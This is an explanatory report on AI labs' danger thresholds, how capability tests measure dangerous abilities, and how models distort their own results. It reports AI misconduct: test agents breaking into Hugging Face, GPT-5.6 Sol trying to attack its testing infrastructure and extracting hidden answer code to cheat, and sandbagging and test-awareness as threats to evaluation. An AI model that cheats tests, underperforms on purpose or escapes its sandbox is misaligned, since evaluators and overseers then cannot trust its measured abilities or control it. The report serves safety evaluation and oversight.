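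In 2025, Anthropic split its threshold for automated AI research in two. The lower threshold was the ability to "fully automate entry-level AI research work", and the higher one was the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", meaning the combined growth in computing power and in how efficiently developers use it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* has since replaced the version of the policy that contained these thresholds.

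OpenAI's equivalent of the higher threshold is Critical in self-improvement. A model reaches it by being a superhuman research scientist, or by letting the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, for several months in a row. OpenAI gives the example of going from its o1 model to its o3 model in four weeks. The speed criterion is easier to check than "dramatic acceleration", although the company still has to decide what counts as a generation.

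OpenAI itself calls the number a lagging indicator. If "several months" means three, the company would have made as much progress as 15 months at the 2024 pace would bring before a model met the criterion.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and it sets alert thresholds below them so that it can prepare before a model becomes dangerous. The gap needed depends on how fast models improve. If scores on a test rise by three points a month and new safeguards take four months to build, the alert threshold has to be at least 12 points below the dangerous level. If the company tests only every two months, a model could cross the alert threshold just after one test and go unnoticed until the next, so the gap should be 18 points. Even an 18-point gap would be too small if a new model scored 20 points higher than the last one.

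OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely to cross" one of its danger levels, but it has no separate alert threshold. This standard is more flexible than a fixed margin and harder for an outsider to check.

### Where a number decides and where judgement does

Nobody can test directly whether a model would help a terrorist kill thousands of people, so testers use proxies. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers, and gives each test an "indicative threshold", a score that suggests the model may have reached a danger level. OpenAI can follow up with slower studies, such as laboratory trials with human participants. Testers are also supposed to draw out the model's full ability, which they call "elicitation". They do this by using the best available tools and a version of the model that rarely refuses, because a determined attacker may get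 past refusals.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, released with the model on 3 September 2026, gives the results of four tests for the High level in biology.

| Test | Cut-off | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Knowledge gained only by practice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
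| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

These cut-offs are based on the performance of human experts. For three of the tests, the cut-off is roughly the score of an expert who does better than 80% of other experts. For the test of practical knowledge, it is the score for always choosing the experts' most common answer.

Astra passed three of the four cut-offs, one of them only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. That test, which covers practical knowledge, has 60 questions and a cut-off of 48. Judging by the percentages, Astra answered 38 correctly and refused, or deliberately gave an incomplete answer to, another 16. It would have needed to answer at least 10 of those 16 correctly to pass without the rule. It got 86% of the other 44 right, so it probably could have done so, unless the questions it refused were much harder. Counting refusals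 as correct is a good rule because it stops a developer from lowering a model's danger score by training it to refuse.

The cut-offs for Critical biology have a much weaker basis. No group of experts provides an obvious standard for a "highly dangerous novel threat", so OpenAI relied on expert opinion. For three of its four tests, it surveyed 14 outside experts and held internal discussions, and it says those thresholds were difficult to set. Astra scored below the cut-off on all four tests. It came closest on one that involves predicting how well altered virus shells would form, where it scored 0.528 against a preliminary cut-off of 0.600. A slightly more cautious group of advisers might have chosen 0.500, which both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, would have reached.

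Under the 2025 framework, passing a cut-off is not enough to establish that a model has reached a level, because the decision also "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". In biology, that judgement starts from a list of scores and cut-offs, but in cybersecurity, OpenAI gave Astra its Critical level by weighing benchmark results and expert assessments without a comparable set of cut-offs.

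### Who signs off, and what follows

The results go to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders from different departments. The group can decide that a model has or has not reached a threshold, or ask for more research. It then recommends safeguards, which OpenAI's top executives can approve or reject, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. The advisory group can consult outside experts but doesn't have to, and no outsider has a vote.

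Outsiders also cannot easily tell who does these assessments, which matters because they depend so much on judgement. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for them. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

OpenAI promises to publish its test results and the reasoning behind its decision for each major release, although it may summarize or redact them to protect security or intellectual property. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release and security against theft during development. A model rated Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

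OpenAI both writes the standard and decides whether it has met it, so the stop is not automatic. Safeguards at both levels must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which could mean reducing it to one in a thousand or one in a million. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, found the 2025 version clearly better than the old one. But it objected that the framework's sections on safeguards generally leave out how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, and concluded that the document was not much of a commitment.

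### What "cannot rule out" means

When it is unclear whether a model has a dangerous ability, a developer must either assign the danger level only once it has good evidence that the model has it, or assign the level unless it has good evidence that the model lacks it. OpenAI took the second approach on 7 August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then still in development, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

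The case for this default is that leaving a dangerous model unprotected is much worse than protecting a harmless one. Let *p* be the probability that a model has the dangerous ability, *M* the harm from leaving a dangerous model unprotected, and *F* the harm from protecting a harmless one. Protection is worthwhile when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). If *M* is 50 times *F*, the developer should add protections whenever *p* is above about 2%, even if many of the protected models turn out to be harmless.

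But a level assigned as a precaution describes how the developer will treat the model, and anyone who reads it as a measurement will overestimate what the model can do. The level can also depend on the quality of the tests. Once models score near the maximum on a test, developers can no longer use it to show that a new model falls short of the danger level, so they may have to assign precautionary levels more often even if models stop improving.

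In biology, OpenAI thought that two of the three High tests that Astra passed may have become too easy to be informative, and it concluded that Astra should be "precautionarily treated as High". It added that laboratory studies with people might change this conclusion. In cybersecurity, OpenAI believed that Astra met the Critical threshold, so the two danger levels in the system card rest on different standards of proof.

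For Critical biology, by contrast, OpenAI seems to presume that a model is below the threshold unless tests show otherwise. Because Astra passed none of the four cut-offs, OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. Yet the company also describes its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better prompts or tools might draw out more. If so, a score just below a cut-off is weak evidence that the model is below the threshold. Astra fell far short on some tests, which is more reassuring. For example, it scored at most 0.45 on predicting which animals' cells certain coronaviruses could enter, where the cut-off was 0.75.

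OpenAI could make its levels much easier to interpret by stating each time whether the level is a finding or a precaution, and by giving a rough estimate of the probability that the model has the ability.

### OpenAI's cyber levels in 2026

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | OpenAI releases the first model that it treats as High in cybersecurity |
| July | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face |
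| 7 August | OpenAI cannot rule out that Astra is Critical |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training for two weeks and is still holding back its largest planned run |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run |
| 1 September | OpenAI declares Astra Critical |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra, with limits on advanced cyber work |

The High level in February was expected, because OpenAI had already written that it was planning "as though each new model could reach 'High'". In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems. Three or four weeks later, OpenAI announced its conclusion about Astra, which it had reached the day before, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests.

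As a result of that announcement, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began to monitor every use of the model that involved tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of the new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models.

By 1 September, OpenAI had stronger evidence. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build working attacks from known flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Astra may have seen some of those flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then remembered a different one and used that. So OpenAI built a new test from 20 flaws that had become public between June and August. Astra did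 much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during it.

In the expert-led assessments, Astra built a chain of attacks that escaped a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also found several flaws in a hardened operating system and combined them to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

The results are impressive, but the threshold requires flaws of all severity levels in "many" hardened systems, and the published examples cover only a few. OpenAI may have unpublished evidence, or it may have inferred that a model able to break into two well-protected systems can probably break into many more. That inference is plausible because browsers and operating systems are among the most heavily defended software, but outsiders cannot check it from these examples.

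OpenAI continued development despite the Critical classification. It had restarted its large training run four days before the announcement, after adding new safety and security requirements, and it released Astra two days after the announcement. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any model became Critical. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called that framework the foundation of its approach. On 18 August it described the revision as future work, and on 1 September it applied the 2025 definition. The 2025 framework had left the Critical standard for safeguards to be specified later, so readers had no standard written in advance for checking OpenAI's claim that Astra's safeguards were sufficient.

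The break-in shows that agents can get into another company's systems when OpenAI has not declared any model Critical. It happened before OpenAI mentioned the Critical level, but it does not show that OpenAI was slow to recognize what Astra could do, because Astra took no part in it.

The High level came about five months before the incident and covered roughly the right danger. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI had warned that High cyber models able to act alone for long periods might get around sandboxing (isolation from other systems) and monitoring. The framework required safeguards against this before large-scale internal use. But before the incident, OpenAI did not apply its monitoring to every training and test run in which models used tools. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes that the safeguards it used for released products at the time would have prevented the break-in. If that is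 right, the High level was a useful warning, but OpenAI failed to apply its protections widely enough.

The incident may also have made OpenAI quicker to suspect that Astra was Critical. The company describes the two developments as separate, but people may well need less evidence to take precautions just after their agents have broken into another company. One case is not enough to tell how much of the change from High to Critical was due to the model's greater capability rather than the developer's greater caution.

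The 7 August statement was the more useful warning for outsiders who defend computer systems, because it came 27 days before Astra's release, while the firmer declaration came two days before.

The levels are also a poor guide to how a model will behave. OpenAI later gave models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, a High model, tried to do so in 56% of tests when run without its production safeguards. Astra, which had a higher level, never did.

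### Twelve frameworks compared with older industries

OpenAI's reliance on judgement is typical of the twelve developers in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the scorecard based partly on practice in older industries. In the approach it recommends, a developer first states the largest risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. The developer then works out which test results would indicate a risk above that limit, and how effective its safeguards would have to be to bring the risk back within it. If the safeguards fall short, the developer pauses.

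Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A developer that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. In risk analysis and evaluation, the category that includes thresholds, the same developer would score only 39%.

Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, which is the most serious weakness for danger levels. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Without a stated limit, nobody outside the company can tell whether a threshold is in the right place. Most developers also scored close to zero on committing to look for unknown dangers. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development.

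The scores are low partly because the comparison is demanding. Airlines have decades of accident records, but nobody has comparable data on AI-enabled pandemics. A developer could also improve its score by publishing a precise risk limit it couldn't measure. But vague limits make a company's decisions hard to predict. Someone who read OpenAI's framework in early 2026 could reasonably have expected development to stop altogether if a model reached Critical. Instead, there was a series of partial pauses and a release.

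OpenAI has since begun to rely on more than thresholds. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The long-term aim is a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about a system's risks. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and from internal use to release. It also reports that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet its safety standards. A safety case can cover a model's behaviour and safeguards as well as its abilities, but it is even harder to reduce to a single public level.

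OpenAI has also proposed industry-wide thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Perplexity would give companies a common number, unlike the label "Critical". But it measures general ability, so companies would still need other tests to show whether a model could break into a power grid or help someone make a pathogen.

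## How well do capability tests measure dangerous ability?

Capability tests usually identify the more capable of two models, but they are much less reliable at measuring how far apart the two are or how much harm either could do outside the test. Danger levels and public trackers both depend on test scores, so errors in the tests carry over into the warnings.

The best-known capability measure is the time horizon, from the research non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). It relates to danger indirectly, because tasks such as breaking into a network or automating AI research take many steps. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that AI agents seemed to fail more often because they couldn't string steps together than because they lacked the skill for a single step.

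### From human times to a horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a two-hour horizon is as likely to succeed as fail at a task that takes a skilled person two hours. The model usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person, so the horizon is not the length of time it can work alone.

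METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures time horizons. METR uses a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whose results a program can check. For most tasks, it pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to try them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half, so one slow person affects the geometric mean less. Each model attempts every task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated, and METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from how long a task takes people.

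The curve is logistic, so it falls smoothly from near 100% on very short tasks to near 0% on very long ones. The chance of success is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*), where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* is how steeply success falls. Suppose a model gets the results in the middle column below. A curve with *h* = 2 hours and *k* = 1 fits them well.

| Human time | Observed success | Fitted success |
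|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 90% | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 78% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 70% | 67% |
| 2 hours | 48% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% | 33% |
| 8 hours | 19% | 20% |

The curve crosses 50% at two hours and 80% at 30 minutes, so the model's 50% horizon is two hours and its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. If success fell more steeply with task length, with *k* = 2, a model with the same 50% horizon would have an 80% horizon of one hour. A 50% horizon alone therefore does not show how reliable a model is on shorter tasks.

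The relevant point on the curve depends on who is using the model. A company that wants to delegate work needs a high success rate. A criminal who can try again after each failure may accept 10%, and the model in the table reaches that rate on tasks that take a person 18 hours. METR publishes horizons at 50% and 80%, which probably understate the length of task that a patient attacker could attempt.

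A 50% success rate can also combine tasks that a model always completes with tasks that it always fails. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew only the horizon could not tell which group a particular attack would fall into.

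### How firm the numbers are

METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, which showed unusually clearly how much the choice of tasks affects the results. It expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228. It also removed 15 tasks and changed the description or estimated time of another 53, generally because they were confusing, easy to cheat on or incorrectly scored. The horizon of GPT-5, an unchanged model, rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Because horizons fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131.

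METR thinks the new task set is better, and most of the new estimates fell within the error margins of the old ones, but those margins are wide. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% interval of 170 to 729 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, the estimate was 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). To locate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes, and Opus 4.6 could complete some of the hardest in the set. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real or a statistical accident.

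By May, METR was warning that its existing tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member doubted that colleagues could build software tasks long enough to measure that year's models. Agents had already done some very well-specified jobs that would take a person weeks or months, such as writing a web browser.

### The November 2026 update

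*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's 20 November update, includes much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace it would grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the seven-month doubling time that METR first published in 2025.

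METR had stopped trusting its old tasks at 16 hours, so it needed longer ones to measure up to a 40-hour week. But most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates. In January, METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Timing people on tasks this long takes a lot of work. If three people attempted each of 30 week-long tasks, they would need 3,600 hours in total, or about two years of full-time work.

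Errors in these estimates distort the horizon. If METR's experts think a 20-hour task takes 40 hours, a model that has an even chance of completing it gets twice the horizon it should. If they overestimate the longest tasks the most, models will also appear to improve faster than they do. The estimates could also be too low, since people often underestimate how long large projects take.

The open-ended tasks gave less impressive results. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which its own researchers scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. It also reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Both findings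 can be true only if a design can pass METR's bar without being useful. Either way, models seem to have gone from clearly inadequate to nearly good enough in a year.

Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) had used a similar set of rated conceptual arguments when it tested Opus 5.5 in September. These tasks require judgement about what is worth doing or whether an argument is sound, and no program can mark them reliably. METR has few of them, so it cannot yet estimate how fast models are improving. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are by nature harder to study and especially to quantify. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks but thought a fuller understanding would take much more work.

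AI models do better on tasks that are easy to check than on tasks that need judgement, which is probably more reassuring about some dangers than others. It may take months to find out whether a research direction was the right choice, so weak judgement could hold back automated AI research. But a hacker finds out within seconds whether an exploit works, so offensive hacking resembles the tasks on which the time horizon is growing fastest.

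### What happens in real work

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (2026), published the day after the update, the author and investor Ramez Naam argued that charts of this kind badly overstate what AI can do in practice. He used data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published about agents doing the work of the companies' own employees. He estimated the 80% success horizon at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's chart were 41 times higher than Google's figure and 33 times higher than OpenAI's. He also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon had grown much more slowly between June and October than those estimates predicted.

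Part of the gap arises because the two sides time different people. METR times people who have never seen the project before, and compares them to new hires or freelancers. Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. Even if experts were ten times faster, the remaining gap would be about threefold at OpenAI and fourfold at Google, which is still large enough to matter for forecasts of when AI will automate research.

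His finding about slow growth depends heavily on the 80% success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates in March and October for tasks in two length ranges. We can place each group at the geometric midpoint of its range, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and fit the type of curve METR uses through the two points.

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
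| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On these rough figures, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, fairly close to METR's trend, while the 80% horizon hardly grew. If they are right, agents became much better at long tasks but remained unreliable at short ones. The 80% figures are especially uncertain because they lie far outside the range of the data. Naam's conclusion matters more to employers who need dependable agents than to people worried about attackers who can tolerate failure.

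OpenAI employees may also have given agents different tasks as the models improved. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on OpenAI's data, notes that the company itself warns of this. Suppose agents' success rate rises from 40% to 80% on easy three-hour tasks and from 5% to 30% on hard ones. If researchers used to delegate nine easy tasks for every hard one and now delegate equal numbers, overall success rises only from 36.5% to 55%, an increase of about half, even though the rate has at least doubled on both kinds of task.

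Usage data can also overstate agents' ability, because people avoid delegating tasks they expect an agent to fail. An average success rate can hide large differences between tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve its models.

MIT Technology Review found that people disagree about how to interpret the gap between tests and work. METR had already published much of the case for caution. It warns that its tasks are much tidier than most paid work, that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. Naam's criticism is therefore strongest against forecasters who treat an hour on METR's chart as an hour of office work. The criticism also leaves out most data from Anthropic, which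 has published less detail than OpenAI and redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### What a combined score hides

Many of the estimates Naam criticizes start from the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR measures only some models, but the research group Epoch AI can calculate its index for any model with results on a few common benchmarks. Epoch AI described its method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The method resembles chess ratings, which can compare players who have never met but have faced the same opponents.

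Each model gets a capability *C*, and each benchmark gets a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*. The predicted score is 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))), and a computer searches for the values that best fit all the known scores. If *a* is 0.1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, a model 10 points above it 73%, and a model 20 points above it 88%. A benchmark that every model has nearly mastered does little to distinguish the best models, while a harder one can separate them. The size of a point is arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by assigning values to two reference models.

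Naam describes a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Epoch AI estimates progress at 14 points a year, which implies a doubling every 4.3 months. OpenAI's internal version of the index rose by 16.4 points a year, which implies a doubling every 3.7 months. Both figures are close to METR's doubling time. However, the rule is based on models that METR had already measured, and it may not hold for more capable ones.

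Measuring ability with a single number also means assuming that it is mostly one thing. Suppose one model scores 90% on coding and 50% on biology, and another scores the reverse. If the benchmarks are equally difficult and their scores rise equally steeply with ability, the two models get the same index, though someone worried about pathogens should care much more about the second. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures that mostly test programming and mathematics, and warned that other abilities may not have sped up in the same way. A rise in the index could therefore come almost entirely from coding.

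Gregory Lewis makes a more basic objection in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026). One degree Celsius is the same amount of extra heat anywhere on the scale, but nobody has shown that one point on a benchmark is always the same amount of extra ability. Test scores can show that one model is better than another, but not how many times better. If he is right, scores could rise steadily by 14 points a year while danger stays low for years and then jumps when models acquire the last skill needed for an attack.

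Human time has the advantage of being a real unit. But going from one hour to two may require a different increase in ability than going from 20 hours to 40, so Lewis's objection also applies to a straight line on METR's chart.

### Wrong answer keys and full marks

A model can lose marks because the test is wrong. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, was long the standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. A model that solved every problem correctly in its own way might therefore score only about 84%.

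The audit also found that frontier models had been trained on some of the problems. A model that has memorized the official solution can pass a faulty test that rejects other correct answers. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect more memorization rather than better programming.

Epoch AI had similar trouble with FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult math problems. In June 2026, it released *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* as part of an update that fixed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Wrong answer keys usually make a model look weaker than it is, so evaluators could miss a dangerous ability. Leaked questions make a model look stronger and could cause a false alarm. These errors may not cancel out, because a test may have much more of one than the other.

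Even a perfect test stops being useful for comparing models once they get nearly everything right, because a much more capable model can hardly score any higher. This problem is called saturation. *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* (Karnofsky, 2025) observed that lasting benchmarks had become difficult to create. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, October 2025) put the best result on FrontierMath at about 25%. On the hardest tier, the best score had been about 5% at its launch in July 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI) reported that by September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected version of that tier and then solved the last problem that no AI had managed. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

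Saturation is less harmful when a test is used to judge whether a model has reached a danger level, provided the cut-off has a clear meaning. A model that gets full marks on a test of practical virology has passed the standard set by human experts, however much better the next model is. Saturation matters more when a developer needs to show that a model is still below a danger level.

### How hard the testers try

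A test result also depends on how thoroughly the testers elicit the model's abilities. Before running its main tests, METR tries the model on a small practice set, chooses the agent software that suits it and fixes failures that don't reflect a lack of ability. It then checks that the model had enough computing time. But testers often have little time. Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5, METR had ten business days of access for its capability tests and used five tasks. A criminal group or a government could spend months looking for better ways to elicit a model's abilities.

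An attacker can get better results from a model just by spending more, without any extra skill. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested models on long simulated cyberattacks, allowing 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) instead of 10 million improved results by up to 59%. A low score on a small budget is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe in the hands of a rich attacker.

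The software around a model can matter even more. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the ARC Prize Foundation on 3 September 2026, reports two scores for the same model. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard testing software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long session.

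The standard software gives every developer's model the same conditions, so 62.7% is the fairer figure for comparing Astra with its rivals. Someone assessing danger should give more weight to 99.9%, because an attacker will use whatever works best. A public indicator that includes only the standardized score may therefore understate the danger.

METR found much smaller effects when it replaced its own testing software, Vivaria, with Inspect, which the UK institute developed. On the same tasks, METR's estimate of the horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, while its estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164. The estimated gap between the two models therefore grew from 28 minutes to 86. In a task-by-task comparison, the difference between Vivaria and Inspect was statistically significant for o3 but not for Sonnet 4.5, whose apparent gain may be due to chance.

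All these methods assume that the model is trying. A model that recognizes a test and deliberately underperforms can defeat careful elicitation.

### From biology tests to the laboratory

Even a test with correct answers, enough difficult questions and skilled testers measures only what the model can do on the test. The clearest evidence of how much test performance can differ from real danger comes from biology.

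AI models, including OpenAI's Astra, now beat most human experts on several biology tests. These results might mean that a beginner with such a model could do much of what a trained virologist can. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested this in a laboratory with earlier models.

Researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. The participants then attempted laboratory tasks resembling the steps needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. About four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

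The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence that they gave no help. Because so few participants succeeded, a rough 95% interval for the effect of AI on the success rate runs from a drop of nine percentage points to a gain of six, and a gain of six points would nearly double the rate. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, although the differences could be due to chance.

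A model can score well on a test and still give a novice little help in the laboratory, because testing the model alone leaves out the obstacles the novice faces. Test questions are well written and contain the relevant facts, but a novice may not know which facts are relevant, may not notice that a culture is contaminated, and may not recognize a bad answer. The novice also has to do the work by hand, and written advice is a poor substitute for hands-on practice.

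The result may not hold for newer models. The trial's models came out about a year before Astra, and no research group appears to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026. Better models might respond to the novice with more useful questions or detect mistakes in photographs. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who already have the manual skills and might benefit more from expert advice. A weak result for novices is therefore not enough to determine whether a model has reached OpenAI's Critical level in biology.

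If a laboratory trial finds that a model gives participants little help, we should therefore lower our estimate of the danger indicated by a high biology score, but only moderately and not for long. These trials take months to run, and developers have usually released better models by the time the results appear.

### From cyber ranges to defended networks

Cyber tests should predict real harm more closely, because an agent can carry out an attack itself. The UK's AI Security Institute tests whether agents can do this on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks built for practising attacks. A range that represents a company's network takes 32 steps to take over, and one that represents an industrial control system takes seven.

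On the company network, with a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Two months later, the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in three of ten attempts with a larger token budget. A range is much harder than separate hacking puzzles because the agent has to remember what it has found and use each success to reach the next part of the network.

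But the ranges lacked active defenders, and the agents paid no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network. Defenders could greatly reduce its success rate. Suppose they have a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the attacker at each of 32 steps. Even an agent that never makes a technical mistake would then complete the attack only 19% of the time. If the chance were 2% per step, it would succeed 52% of the time. The agent's score on a range without defenders would be the same in both cases.

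Real attackers also have advantages that a range may leave out. They can deceive employees and buy stolen passwords. They can also give up on a difficult target and look for an easier one, so they do not need to beat the average company's defences. If only 1% of 10,000 companies were as poorly defended as the range, an agent that could beat the range would have about 100 potential victims.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which shows that agents can get past a real company's defences as well as hack simulated networks, although one case can't show how often such attacks would succeed. A strong result on a simulated network is therefore already good evidence that a model could harm poorly defended organizations. To learn how well it would do against better defended ones, testers would have to add defenders who respond to the attack, then report how often those defenders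 stop it.

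## Can a model distort its own test results?

A model can distort its test results by cheating, which makes it look more capable than it is, or by deliberately underperforming (sandbagging), which makes it look less capable. It may also recognize that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and change its behaviour, which can make it look safer or more dangerous than it is.

Undetected cheating tends to make an indicator of ability raise false alarms, and sandbagging tends to make it miss dangerous abilities. Evaluation awareness matters most for tests of conduct, such as those that measure how often an agent exceeds its instructions. A model that recognizes a test may also use that knowledge to cheat or to sandbag.

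### Three time horizons for one model

Cheating has produced the largest measured distortion. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored those runs.

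| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

With a time horizon of 11.3 hours, Sol would be roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that at 270 hours, Sol would have an even chance of completing a task that takes a person nearly seven working weeks. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Other known errors in time horizons are much smaller. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, estimated that if METR's figures for how long tasks take people were all wrong by as much as people's times typically differ, horizons would change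 by a factor of 2.3.

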